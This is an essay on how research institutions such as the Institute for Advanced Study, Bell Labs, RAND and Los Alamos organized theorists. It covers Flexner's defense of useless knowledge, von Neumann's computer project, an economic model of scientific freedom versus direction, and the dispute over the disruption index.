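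In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Flexner (1939) recalled a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who meant to devote his fortune to education in useful subjects. Eastman thought Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer, was the most useful worker in science. Flexner answered that Marconi was inevitable, because James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz had detected them in 1887. Flexner said that neither had cared about practical use, and that Marconi had added only the last technical detail, a receiver that engineers later abandoned.

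Flexner told similar stories about electricity, bacteriology and geometry. If the discoverers themselves could not foresee the uses, an administrator who pays only for work that seems useful will miss some of the most valuable discoveries without knowing it. Flexner concluded that patrons should choose able people and leave them alone. He admitted that this would support some harmless cranks and waste some money, but he thought the benefits of bacteriology alone far exceeded everything wasted in developing it.

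Flexner's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He chose successes, and a fair count would include the curiosity-driven work that nobody used. He described Michael Faraday as never interested in utility, but Faraday spent decades advising the authority that ran England's lighthouses. Flexner conceded that practical difficulties sometimes prompt theoretical work, as when Louis Pasteur studied diseased vines and the brewing of beer. His examples also involve long delays. Twenty-two years passed between Maxwell's theory and Hertz's waves, and almost fifteen between Einstein's papers on an ideal gas and their use in explaining liquid helium. A program with a ten-year deadline would have ended before either result could help it.

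The delays would not have troubled Flexner, who refused to justify the IAS by its usefulness. He hoped that useless knowledge would go on having consequences, but thought a mathematical truth needed no more justification than a symphony. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Abraham Flexner*, the essay grew out of a memo he wrote in 1921 for the General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity. He also gave a version of it as a speech at the opening of the Squibb Institute for Medical Research, which belonged to a drug company that needed useful results (Flexner, 1938).

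### Money, appointments and size

Louis Bamberger, a Newark department store owner, and his sister, Caroline Bamberger Fuld, endowed the IAS with $5 million. By 1939, according to TIME's *Education*, it had another $3 million. At a 4 percent return, $8 million would let the IAS spend $320,000 a year without asking anyone to approve a project.

The founding plan relieved researchers of all teaching. The Harvard Crimson's *Highest Learning* reported in 1931 that the IAS would ignore race, religion and sex in choosing people, and would postpone a subject if it could not find a first-rate professor. This let it hire whoever became available, and in 1933 the Nazis began driving scholars out of German universities. Flexner wrote that the IAS was indebted to Hitler for Einstein, Hermann Weyl and John von Neumann.

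Flexner's essay names sixteen professors: six in the school of mathematics, five in humanistic studies, and five in economics and politics. They had permanent posts, and each school ran its own affairs. A new group of members joined them every year and had the same freedom. When a Harvard professor with a stipend asked about his duties, Flexner told him he had none, "only opportunities". By 1939 members had come from 22 foreign countries and 39 American institutions.

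Flexner insisted that the IAS remain small. He was proud that it had no faculty meetings or committees, which is possible only when the faculty is small enough to settle its business over lunch, say six professors rather than sixty.

For most of the 1930s the IAS had no building of its own. Its mathematicians were guests in Fine Hall, Princeton University's mathematics building, and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An early history of computing at Princeton* describes the life they shared there with the university's mathematicians. Flexner said that people from the university and the IAS mixed so freely that nobody could tell them apart. So the early IAS was free of a university's duties but still had contact with its students and the use of its library and laboratories. In 1939 the IAS moved to Fuld Hall, on the outskirts of the town.

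Felix Frankfurter, a law professor and a trustee of the IAS, doubted that scholars would avoid trouble just because they had no duties. Academe Blog's *Felix Frankfurter on Knowledge and Action in Challenging Times* (2024) quotes a letter of November 1934 in which he objected to the phrase "a paradise of scholars". He told Flexner that Eden had been an excellent place for one person, but not for two and a snake. Flexner still ended his essay with almost the same phrase.

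### An engineering project in Fuld Hall

In late 1945 the IAS broke most of Flexner's rules by taking on von Neumann's project to build a general-purpose electronic computer for science. In 1944 von Neumann had met Herman Goldstine, the army officer who was liaison to the team building the ENIAC, a 30-ton calculator, at the University of Pennsylvania. The ENIAC's engineers were already planning its successor, and in the spring of 1945 von Neumann drafted a logical design for it. He described the computer by what its parts did (arithmetic, memory, control, input and output) rather than by the components available at the time. The design stored instructions in the same memory as numbers, so operators could change the problem without rewiring the machine.

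The Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) had no laboratory, and von Neumann needed its permission to build anything there. The engineers started in the basement of Fuld Hall. The IAS's *Finding Aid for Director's Office* names the Atomic Energy Commission, the Office of Naval Research and several branches of the Army as the computer's main sponsors. The IAS contributed some money, staff and housing. RCA worked closely on the early stages and IBM on other aspects, but neither company provided funding. The total cost is uncertain, but *IAS Machine (Institute for Advanced Study Computer)*, an unofficial account, puts it at under $1 million.

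Contract funding was very different from an endowment. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding Aid for the Electronic Computer Project (ECP) Records* lists progress reports for the Army under five successive contracts, which covered three years, two years, one year, one year, and two and a half years. The project also had a steering committee, whose minutes run from 1950 to 1954. Military money went not only to the engineers but also to some of the purest mathematicians at the IAS. The director's files on the project include a Navy contract of 1947–48 under the names of Marston Morse, Carl Ludwig Siegel and Weyl.

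Memory caused the most trouble. The machine stored its data as patterns of electric charge on the faces of 40 cathode-ray tubes, each with 32 rows of 32 spots. Each tube held one binary digit of every 40-digit number, so reading the same spot on all the tubes at once gave a complete number. The memory held 40,960 binary digits, about 5 kilobytes. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Electronic Computer Project* quotes the historian William Aspray, who found that the engineers needed nearly six years, almost twice as long as they had expected, but built a faster and generally more powerful machine than its rivals.

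### Free designs

Quarrels over credit and patents had split the ENIAC team, and von Neumann was determined to keep his own project's advances in the public domain. In June 1946 he, Goldstine and Arthur Burks completed a report on the logical design. The project followed it with detailed engineering reports about every six months until 1949, and distributed them widely. The Institute's history lists twelve copies of the machine, including RAND's JOHNNIAC and others at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Stockholm, Sydney and Moscow. Los Alamos and Argonne, another nuclear laboratory, finished their copies before the IAS finished the original. According to Computer History Wiki's *IAS computer*, these copies were the machine's most significant contribution.

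The design also spread through people who had worked on it. Willis Ware, an engineer on the project until 1951, joined RAND in 1952. In 1953 William Gunning, who worked on RAND's copy, wrote that builders of copies tended to emphasize their own changes and forget how much they owed to Julian Bigelow, the chief engineer at Princeton.

Publishing everything suited both the academic institute and its sponsors. The Army and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted computers at their own laboratories, and free designs helped them get several while paying to develop only one. A company hoping to sell computers would have had good reason to keep its drawings secret.

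### Weather forecasts and a thermonuclear calculation

Von Neumann was interested in predicting the weather, and the project included a meteorology group under Jule Charney. A computer can forecast by dividing the map into a grid, calculating how the air at each point will change over a short time step, and repeating. The step has to be shorter than the time the fastest wave in the equations takes to travel between neighboring grid points, or errors grow until the forecast is useless. With points 300 kilometers apart and waves traveling at 300 meters a second, the limit is 1,000 seconds, so a one-day forecast needs at least 87 steps.

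Charney had simplified the equations so that these fast waves, which hardly affect the weather, dropped out. He did this by assuming that large-scale winds stay close to a balance between pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation. If the fastest remaining motion is 30 meters a second, nine steps are enough. These round numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a theoretical idea could speed up a forecast as much as a computer ten times faster.

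Group members Norman Phillips and Joseph Smagorinsky went on to distinguished careers. The Institute traces the first computer models of weather and climate to the group's work. A staff list from 1954–55 divides the project into directors, meteorologists, consultants, coders and service meteorologists, which is closer to the organization of wartime T Division than to anything in Flexner's essay.

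The machine's first long job was a weapons calculation. In the summer of 1951, before its formal dedication, Los Alamos scientists, who then relied on outside computers, used it for a large thermonuclear problem they had brought with them. Bigelow recalled that it ran day and night for about 60 days with only about half a dozen errors. An institute founded to keep scholars away from practical demands had helped with the hydrogen bomb, though it supplied computing time rather than advice from its faculty.

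### Objections and the end of the project

Some of the faculty had opposed the computer from the start, though the mathematician Oswald Veblen and Frank Aydelotte, who had succeeded Flexner as director, supported it. The Institute's history does not give the opponents' reasons. Most likely they objected because the IAS existed for theory, which is why von Neumann had needed special permission. Steingart (2013), in *Conditional Inequalities*, quotes Morse's view that mathematics "as an art chooses beauty and freedom". A colleague who thought this way had little reason to welcome engineers working under an Army contract, though the remark does not prove that Morse opposed the computer.

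There was also a practical objection. Bigelow described the project's building in 1950 as overflowing with fluid dynamicists, meteorologists and nuclear physicists. Sixteen professors could easily have become a minority in their own institute, and somebody had to manage the people and contracts.

Von Neumann left for Washington in 1955 to serve on the Atomic Energy Commission, and he died in February 1957. The computer project's final reports to the Navy date from that summer. In October the Institute for Advanced Study (1957) told the computer staff that its library was basically for members, but that they could use it because of the computer's history and location. A month later The Harvard Crimson's *The Institute Frontier of Learning* (1957) presented the abandonment of the computer as a striking example of the Institute's educational theory in practice.

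Princeton University was the main user of the IAS computer in its last years, and the machine went to the Smithsonian in 1960. Charney and Phillips had already moved to MIT. Goldstine went to IBM, where he became a scientific director. Bigelow stayed because the IAS had made him a permanent member in 1951.

This was a reasonable decision by Flexner's standards. The IAS had to stay small, and with copies of its computer running in several countries, computing could advance without its help. But the institute gave up a leading position in two young fields after the professor who had protected them was gone.

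The institute's endowment paid von Neumann's salary and left him free to pursue the idea of a computer, but military sponsors paid for most of the machine. It became useful because he had spent years among people with urgent calculations to do. Robbert Dijkgraaf, a later director, argues that Flexner's institute unintentionally enabled the nuclear and digital revolutions, which gives it too much credit for the computer.

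### Feynman and Hamming on too much freedom

Feynman, who had seen the IAS while at Princeton, thought its professors were harmed by their freedom from duties. *The Dignified Professor* (Feynman and Leighton, 1985) describes them sitting in a lovely house by the woods with no classes and no obligations. Everyone has periods without ideas. A university teacher can get through them by thinking that at least the class is learning something, but a professor with every opportunity and no results begins to feel guilty, and the guilt makes new ideas less likely.

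He also thought isolation removed the source of ideas. Students ask about things a professor gave up on years ago, and experimenters have results that need explaining. He believed nobody at the IAS asked such questions. The IAS took this criticism seriously enough to offer him a special post split between the institute and Princeton University, but he turned it down.

Feynman's own experience only partly supports his view. He was already teaching at Cornell when he found he couldn't do research, and preparing lectures took up much of his time. The head of his laboratory relieved his guilt by telling him that he was teaching well and that anything beyond that was the university's risk. Soon afterwards he saw somebody throw a plate in the cafeteria and worked out, for fun, how its wobble was related to its spin. That led him back to the work that won him the Nobel Prize. Teaching had given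 him a reason to feel useful, but he started working again because of an unimportant problem that nobody had asked him to solve, which is the kind of research Flexner's essay defends.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, went further in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He claimed that the IAS had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created, because people who were superb before they arrived were only good afterwards. He blamed fame as much as leisure, arguing that celebrated scientists feel they should work only on great problems and so neglect the small ones from which great ones grow. He also observed that colleagues who kept their office doors open lost time to interruptions but learned what was worth working on.

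Hamming's comparison of careers before and after an appointment is misleading because the IAS appointed people after exceptional successes, which usually involve some luck as well as ability. Suppose a scientist's results in one decade have a correlation of 0.6 with those in the next, and the IAS picks people whose last decade was three standard deviations above the average for their field. Their next decade will average 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations above it, even if the IAS has no effect on them. They will look superb before and good afterwards, just as Hamming said. His explanation may still be right, but to test it he would have needed to compare the people the IAS appointed with equally successful scientists who stayed where they were.

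### What members and professors did there

Much of the reply to Feynman is that the professors, though they had no students, had plenty of young members to ask them questions. Members were usually younger than the professors and often stayed only a year or two. The Harvard Crimson's *Institute for Advanced Study Frees Scholar* (1953) reported that many of the mathematicians among them were in their mid-twenties and learned from older colleagues such as Weyl and Atle Selberg. When the youngest announced a seminar, the oldest would come to learn.

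Freeman Dyson, for example, came to the IAS as a member in 1948, after a year at Cornell with Bethe and Feynman. That autumn he showed that Feynman's diagrams and the very different-looking methods of Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga were versions of one theory. He had found the problem at Cornell, where many people were arguing about it, and the IAS gave him time to finish solving it.

Selberg was a member in 1948 when he found the key formula for a new proof of the prime number theorem. The theorem says that about x / ln x of the whole numbers up to x are prime. For a million, this gives about 72,400, while the true count is 78,498, and the percentage error shrinks toward zero as x grows. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in 1896 with the calculus of complex numbers, and many doubted that it could be proved any other way. The new proof, which also drew on work by Paul Erdős,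 didn't use that calculus. No engineer needed the new proof, and a department at RAND or Los Alamos would probably not have asked for it.

Permanent professors produced important work too. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete, and physicists still discuss their argument. In 1956 Chen Ning Yang, then a professor at the IAS, and Tsung-Dao Lee of Columbia University questioned whether nature always treats left and right alike, and proposed experiments to test this. Within months Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues had shown that it does not. Yang and Lee wrote their paper while Yang was visiting Brookhaven, a laboratory with a large accelerator. The IAS had no experimenters, but Yang was free to travel because he had no classes to teach.

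Prize counts cannot show how much a stay at the IAS helped, because the IAS tried to invite the people most likely to win prizes and could also invite them after they had won. A note on an online copy of Flexner's essay says that 41 of 57 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, had some affiliation with the IAS, as had 33 Nobel laureates. Measuring the IAS's effect would require comparing members with applicants who narrowly missed a place. One mathematician, who had fallen behind in his subject ten years after his doctorate, left after a year in Princeton with two papers in his head. He told Flexner that he thought the benefit would last five years, perhaps ten, and that he would then come back.

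### Influence through one professor

When the computer contracts ended, the engineers and meteorologists lost their place at Princeton. Because the endowment paid the professors' salaries, they could still choose their own problems, and no sponsor could do to them what new owners did to Bell Labs.

In return, the IAS had almost no say in what others did with its ideas. When von Neumann and Morgenstern's game theory disappointed RAND, nobody at the IAS had the job of finding out why. Von Neumann could take problems and results back and forth because he consulted for RAND and Los Alamos. The IAS allowed this consulting but did not require it of anyone, so it had no duty to replace him when he left.

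## Whether theorists should choose their own problems

A professor at the IAS could work on anything, while T Division at Los Alamos worked mainly on what the bomb required. People who defend free choice often cite Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who compared science to a market in which researchers follow their own judgment and adjust to each other's results. Organizations and Markets' *Why Academic Freedom?* (2010) objects that this argument is too vague to stop an official who wants to intervene a little without planning all of science. Most people who run research programs are in that position, and they need to know how much direction to give and when.

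In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (2008), the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein compared universities, where scientists choose what to work on, with firms, where a manager can choose for them.

### The model

Research in the model has a series of stages and earns money only if every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical line, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative line, which cannot succeed. Scientists find out which line they prefer only after studying the problem, and with probability α they prefer the practical one. Having to follow the line they like less costs them *z*, measured in money.

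Let R be the wage a scientist could earn in another profession and V the value of completing the current stage. Free scientists always do what they prefer, so they will work for R. They follow the practical line with probability α, and the expected gain is αpV − R. Directed scientists always follow the practical line, but there is a 1 − α chance that they will dislike it, so they ask for an extra (1 − α)z. The expected gain is then pV − R − (1 − α)z. This exceeds the gain under freedom by (1 − α)(pV − z), so direction is better when pV is greater than z and freedom is better when it is smaller.

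The condition does not contain α, because scientists who are more likely to work on other problems also want more money to give up that freedom. But α affects how much the choice matters. If α is 0.5, the wrong arrangement loses half the difference between pV and *z*, and if α is 0.9, it loses a tenth. The choice therefore matters less for a laboratory that hires people who already like its problems.

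With p = 0.1, α = 0.5 and z = 1, the two arrangements are equally good at V = 10. If V is 40, a directed scientist produces a gain of 3.5 and a free one 2, before subtracting R from both. If V is 4, the directed scientist loses 0.1 and the free one gains 0.2. (The extra pay here is 0.5. If it were 1, the threshold would be V = 20.)

### Why freedom comes first

Aghion and colleagues describe a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages all succeed. After the first stage, the chance of completing the other nine may be one in a thousand, so success at that stage is worth only about $10 million. Saving $100,000 a year on each scientist's salary can then matter more than keeping everyone on the practical line of work, but by the last stage salaries are trivial compared with the drug's value.

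The numbers used above show the same pattern if the final prize is 100 and R is zero. At the last stage, direction gains 9.5 and freedom gains 5, so reaching that stage is worth 9.5. At the stage before it, freedom is slightly better, gaining 0.475 against 0.45 for direction. One stage earlier, freedom gains about 0.02 and direction loses about 0.45, so a firm that directed its scientists throughout would never start the project.

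In the model, it is never best to start with direction and switch to freedom later. If success at a late stage is so unlikely that freedom is better there, then reaching that stage cannot be worth much, so direction is not the better choice at the stage before it either. This result assumes that all the stages are known in advance, but Los Alamos had to return to fundamental questions about fission when it was already well into its program.

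A funder can also hire more scientists when they cost less. Aghion and colleagues give an example with eight stages, in which each scientist on the practical line has an independent 10 percent chance of success. The best policy is to leave scientists free for the first three stages and direct them for the last five, which gives the whole project a 7.8 percent chance of success. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4 percent, because the firm hires only about two scientists for the second stage. The example exaggerates the advantage by setting the free scientists' wage at zero, which lets the funder hire as many as it likes.

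### What scientists will pay for freedom

The case for freedom is weaker once free scientists earn a realistic wage. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers each postdoctoral biologist received and found that firms that let their scientists publish offered about 25 percent less on average. If the discount for choosing one's own problems is the same, a free scientist costs three quarters as much as a directed one, and is cheaper per hour of useful work only if they choose the practical line more than three quarters of the time. If they choose it less often, direction is better in the model for every project worth doing.

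Aghion and colleagues admit that such discounts are "perhaps not enormous", but argue that the discounts understate the value of freedom. Stern's method covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job, and some scientists would refuse a directed job at any wage. The model also leaves out the salaries of the supervisors needed to direct scientists. *On the Firms’ Decision to Hire Academic* cites a 2014 study by Sauermann and Roach, who found that scientists who trained at top institutions and rated their own ability highly wanted more money to give up publishing.

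Bell Labs seems to have gained from letting its scientists choose their own problems. Nelson (1962) reported in *The Link Between Science and Invention* that its salaries were not especially high for an industrial laboratory, yet it attracted many scientists who would not have worked at any other industrial laboratory. For a theory group of thirty, hiring three or four such people probably matters more than saving a quarter of the payroll.

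### When nobody can recognize the useful line

The basic model assumes that the manager knows which line of research is practical. In an extension, the manager has to make an effort to find out, and one who fails leaves the scientist free to choose. The effort is worth more near the end of a project, so firms become stricter as the project advances. Even a lenient firm has to pay scientists for the risk that it will interfere, because it can't commit to leaving them alone. Aghion and colleagues suggest that universities can make that commitment because their administrators do not profit from the results.

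They do not consider a manager who is confident but wrong. Suppose the manager picks the practical line three quarters of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the scientist's preferences. With the same numbers as before, direction is better only if V is above 20, twice the original threshold. If the manager is right only half the time, which is no better than following the scientist's taste, direction is never better, however large V is.

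The invention of the transistor shows how hard it can be to recognize which line of research will be useful. According to Nelson, the first reports on the Bell Labs semiconductor project did not mention amplifiers. Shockley had a design for one, but it failed. Bardeen explained the failure with a new theory about the surface of semiconductors, and experiments to test the theory led, more or less by surprise, to the first working transistor. Studying how it worked led Shockley to a different design, the junction transistor, which proved the most successful. Nobody had thought of that design when the project began, so no manager could have ordered it.

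Nelson also argued that good scientists often sense that a line of research is promising before they can explain why, so a research director has less basis for choosing problems than they do. This is plausible, but he was generalizing from a project that succeeded, and scientists whose hunches led nowhere were presumably just as sure of them.

Direction may help even when nobody knows which line of research is useful. Aghion and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that all the scientists at a given stage have the same preference. If those scientists chose for themselves, they would all pursue the same line, and a director who knew no more than they did could spread them over several. Nelson accepted that a central authority usually knows more when each person's best choice depends on what many others are doing. He thought this was rare in basic research, where only a few people need to coordinate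 at once.

### Wrong turns that pay off later

A scientist who leaves the practical line may also open new lines of research. Suppose the alternative line has a 5 percent chance of producing an idea that opens two new lines, each worth 10. Directing the scientist away from it then sacrifices an expected value of 0.05 × 2 × 10 = 1, in addition to *z*. Direction is better only if pV is above 2, which again puts the threshold at V = 20. In the model, firms ignore these new lines because they are too far from a payoff to cover the wages they must pay.

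In 1932, for example, Karl Jansky opened the field now called radio astronomy while studying long-distance radiotelephony at Bell Labs. According to Invention & Technology, the company barred him outright from pursuing it, while Nelson says only that it asked him to change his line of research. Astronomy suffered as a result, but it is less clear that the telephone company did.

The statistical evidence on wrong turns is thin. Aghion and colleagues mention a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its core business, but acknowledge that this is hardly a sharp test. A later study, *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016), examined agreements from the late 1990s that made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper for academics to use. New researchers entered the field and explored more varied paths, and scientists did not create fewer new kinds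 of mice. These results support open access to research materials, but the agreements did not change who chose the problems.

### The four organizations compared

The table runs from the most assigned problems to the freest.

| Organization | Where the problems came from | What theorists could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | The bomb program and its deadline | Mostly how to solve them |
| Bell Labs | Engineers' questions and the theorists' own interests, in fields useful to telephony | Which general problems to pursue; after 1956, the physicists had an explicit promise of free choice |
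| RAND | The Air Force's broad concerns and the theorists' own interests | Most topics, if managers would fund them |
| IAS | The theorists themselves | Everything |

Bell Labs and RAND could swap places, since Bell's physicists had more freedom after 1956 than before. Los Alamos and the IAS fit the model well, because Los Alamos was close to a very large payoff and much of the work at the IAS was so far from practical use that nobody could have said which line of research was useful.

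### Questions from the host, choices by the theorist

A host can also supply the questions and let the theorists choose among them. Gilliam's *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* describes this as giving researchers a "long leash, but a narrow fence". Bell Labs rarely told its basic researchers what to do, but it expected their work to have some bearing on the telephone system. James Fisk, one of its presidents, said that out of a thousand scientific problems, perhaps a hundred would be interesting and only one or two would benefit both science and the company. He wanted scientists to find those one or two for themselves.

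Fisk's managers steered research mostly through hiring. Nelson noted that they employed no geneticists and few organic chemists, and added people in fields that looked promising for communications. Scientists who drifted into an unrelated subject could explore it for a while, but if it produced nothing useful to the laboratories, somebody would eventually ask them to return to relevant work or leave. New recruits got less time than senior people.

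Bell Labs also employed systems engineers, who studied both the telephone network and the latest research and looked for ways to connect the two. They might learn that a certain kind of cable was very expensive to maintain and tell the metallurgists. According to Gilliam, about a tenth of the staff did this work, roughly as many as did basic research. A small theory group could not spare that large a share of its people, though Gilliam thinks one systems engineer for every ten basic researchers would be enough in a new organization.

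The experience of John Pierce, who worked at Bell Labs from 1936 to 1971, shows why some researchers want help choosing problems. His managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and then left him alone, which he called "close to cruel and unusual punishment". He found useful problems by talking to colleagues who needed better tubes. He guessed that for every person who needs more freedom, ten need more help finding their way. But Pierce was an engineer, and a mathematician with a long-standing problem to work on might have been glad to be left alone.

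The economic model leads to a similar compromise. Suppose half of the scientists who dislike the practical line dislike it only slightly, as much as they would dislike losing 0.2 in wages. A small bonus can persuade them to take it, which raises the share of scientists on the practical line from one half to three quarters. If R is not too low, this adds only 0.05 to the average wage, compared with 0.5 for full direction. Those who dislike the practical line strongly turn down the bonus and remain free to choose their own work. Aghion and colleagues show that bonuses large enough to persuade everyone would cost at least as much as directing them. A host that offers theorists good questions, an interested audience and a little extra money for answers is using the same method.

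### Evidence for direction and for freedom

One argument for direction is that a program exists for a purpose, and its leaders know better than a single theorist what it lacks and when. Theorists at Los Alamos could help change the laboratory's course in October 1943 because they were already working on its problem. Directed funding may also attract better people. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data on the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, to estimate that targeted research costs more because scientists are reluctant to change topics. But he found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

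After his 1948 paper, Shannon could work on almost whatever he liked at Bell Labs, but Gilliam judges that he achieved little compared with his earlier years. This comparison has the same weakness as Hamming's criticism of the IAS, because it starts from an exceptional success.

The main argument for letting theorists choose their own problems is that they may know things their directors do not. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024), Howell, Rathje and colleagues tested this in a US Air Force program for small firms. Some of the program's competitions specified the product the Air Force wanted, and others let firms propose anything it might need. The researchers compared firms that had just won an award with firms that had just missed one. Winning an open competition raised the chance of a later military contract outside the program by 11 percentage points and the chance of a patent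 by 9. Winning a competition for a specified product had no positive effect on either, though it made firms more likely to win further awards from the same program.

These firms did applied work rather than theory, and it was fairly close to a payoff, where the model predicts that direction should do better. Howell and colleagues think openness worked because firms could offer technologies the Air Force did not know about. The Air Force was then like a manager who cannot recognize the useful line of work. Their result supports the middle arrangement more than the IAS one, because the firms still had to propose something their customer could use.

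Redirecting scientists is also expensive. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million in funding to change 30 percent of their research, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. Scientists who won targeted grants did move toward the requested topic, but the change faded after four to five years. This favors steering by hiring, as Bell Labs did, since a new recruit may already want to work on the right subject. Theorists may be cheaper to redirect than medical researchers because they don't need a new laboratory, but they still have to learn a new field.

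A better test would have theorists and their director rank the same list of problems and settle disagreements by lottery. Years later, outside theorists who did not know who had chosen each problem would judge the results, including any unexpected discoveries. That would show whether the director or the theorists had better judgment, and how often work that missed its original goal was still worthwhile. The test would need several groups. A group of thirty theorists who each choose a new problem every three years, and disagree with the director half the time, would produce about fifty cases in a decade. If one in ten led to something important, there would be only about five successes to compare.

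## Whether the arrangements caused the results

None of the four organizations randomly assigned theorists to different working conditions, so each one's record mixes the effect of its arrangement with the effects of everything else that was unusual about it. A sceptic can explain most of the results without mentioning how the theorists were treated.

The sceptic would first object that these four groups became the examples because they succeeded. Suppose that 40 organizations of the period protected small theory groups, and that 4 of those groups did work people still remember. Suppose also that 400 organizations employed theorists without protecting them, and that 40 of those groups did equally memorable work. One group in ten succeeded either way, so protection made no difference. But a historian who studied only the four famous protected groups would see only successes. To measure the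 effect of protection, the historian would also need to study the 36 forgotten protected groups.

The four also hired at an exceptional time. Quantum mechanics was new in the 1920s, and in the 1930s the Nazis drove many of the people who knew it best out of their jobs. Bethe and three of his eight group leaders in August 1945 (Peierls, Weisskopf and Placzek) came from central Europe, as did Einstein, Weyl and von Neumann at the IAS. The four could also get money unusually easily. The government funded Los Alamos to help win the war and RAND because of the Cold War, Bell Labs received a share of the nation's telephone bills, and the IAS had money from a department store fortune.

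Protection may have been a reward for success. The managers at Bell Labs made their promises to the theoretical physicists in 1956, eight years after Shannon's paper and in the year Bardeen, Shockley and Walter Brattain won the Nobel Prize for the transistor. The Air Force gave RAND a broad contract because civilian scientists had proved useful in the war. The IAS gave permanent posts to people who were already famous. If patrons grant freedom to theorists who have done well, free theorists will have better records even if freedom doesn't improve their work.

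This argument explains the promises of 1956 better than it explains the work that came before them. Bell Labs let Shannon spend time on his theory when few of his colleagues knew what it was, so he had some freedom before he produced the result. But he was already a valued employee, and the sceptic can reply that any sensible manager would have humored him.

### The same people in several places

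Four successes under four arrangements would be better evidence if the organizations had been independent. Von Neumann alone connects three of them. He was a professor at the IAS from 1933 until he died in 1957. He began consulting for Los Alamos in the autumn of 1943 and continued after the war, and by the late 1940s he was also consulting for RAND.

Von Neumann contributed to implosion at the mission laboratory, the computer at the endowed institute and game theory at the independent contractor, so crediting each result to its institution partly counts him three times. The institutions had other people in common too. Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos until 1945 and the IAS from 1947 to 1966, and Shannon spent a year at the IAS before he joined Bell Labs.

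A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much correlation between the cases matters. If any two cases have a correlation of *r*, an average over four of them is about as reliable as an average over 4 / (1 + 3*r*) unrelated cases. If *r* is 0.5, which is only a guess, the four organizations are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, which is too few to compare four arrangements.

But the arrangements partly caused the overlap. Von Neumann could work for so many organizations because the IAS gave him a salary without duties and RAND was willing to pay for a small part of his attention. Weekly teaching at a university might have kept him from both laboratories. Bell Labs also differs somewhat from the other three, since neither the transistor nor information theory depended on him.

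### Organizations that copied RAND

RAND had imitators, so it can be compared with similar organizations that did not become as famous. Hounshell quotes the historian James Allen Smith, who lists six that followed its model, among them Mitre, the Institute for Defense Analyses and the Center for Naval Analyses. Like RAND, they were private nonprofit organizations that did research for government agencies. Hounshell judges that none of RAND's imitators matched it in producing new knowledge or influencing policy.

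He credits the timing and circumstances of RAND's founding as well as its independence. If he is right, a government that copied only RAND's legal form would probably be disappointed. The imitators may have had less protection than RAND, so their record does not show that protection is useless. Smith writes that they gave military planners "routine and sustained access" to skilled researchers, which suggests they did a lot of service work. Hounshell also did not count what the imitators produced, and much of their output was probably advice that outsiders never saw.

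### Measuring disruption

Statistical studies can avoid relying on famous cases by including every paper in a database, even the forgotten ones. The best-known study of this kind is about team size. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published a later version in 2019 as *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*.

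They used the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a paper instead of its references or together with them. Let F be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, and R the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R). If F is 6 and B and R are each 2, the index is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. A value near 1 means the paper has displaced its predecessors. A value near −1 means later papers nearly always cite it alongside them, which researchers in this field call developing an idea.

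Wu and colleagues compared two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One, by Per Bak and others, introduced a model of how systems such as sandpiles organize themselves. Most later papers that cited it did not also cite its references. The other, by Kendall Davis and others, reported a new state of matter, a Bose–Einstein condensate, in sodium atoms, and later papers almost always cited it together with earlier work.

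As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but they were 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent by disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their own work gained recognition later.

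In these data, a "team" is the list of authors on a paper, so the result supports small theory groups less than it seems to. Shannon's 1948 paper had one author, who worked for a company with thousands of employees. T Division had about a hundred people and wrote many reports with one or two names on them. Author lists cannot show whether a theorist does better in a group of thirty or three hundred, or whether the size of the host organization matters. The databases also omit classified reports.

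### The dispute over the index

The percentages also make the underlying differences look larger than they are. Wu and colleagues worked mostly with percentile ranks, and Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) point out in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that most papers score very close to zero. A tiny change in the index can therefore move a paper past millions of others.

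Their main criticism is that longer reference lists push the index toward zero. In the example above, suppose the new paper had also cited one famous paper that 90 other later papers cite. R rises from 2 to 92, and the index falls from 0.4 to 0.04, although the new paper has had the same effect on its readers. Reference lists have grown a great deal. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same decades, so a comparison across time can make large teams look less disruptive than they are.

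Petersen and colleagues tested this with 18,644 articles that the journal *PNAS* published between 2011 and 2015. Some were longer, online-only articles that averaged 57 references, while the ordinary ones averaged 41. The two kinds had similar numbers of authors and citations. The longer articles had index values closer to zero, and the difference in references explained the whole gap. In a larger sample, after adjusting for references and citations, they found that disruption rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations from 2 authors to 25.

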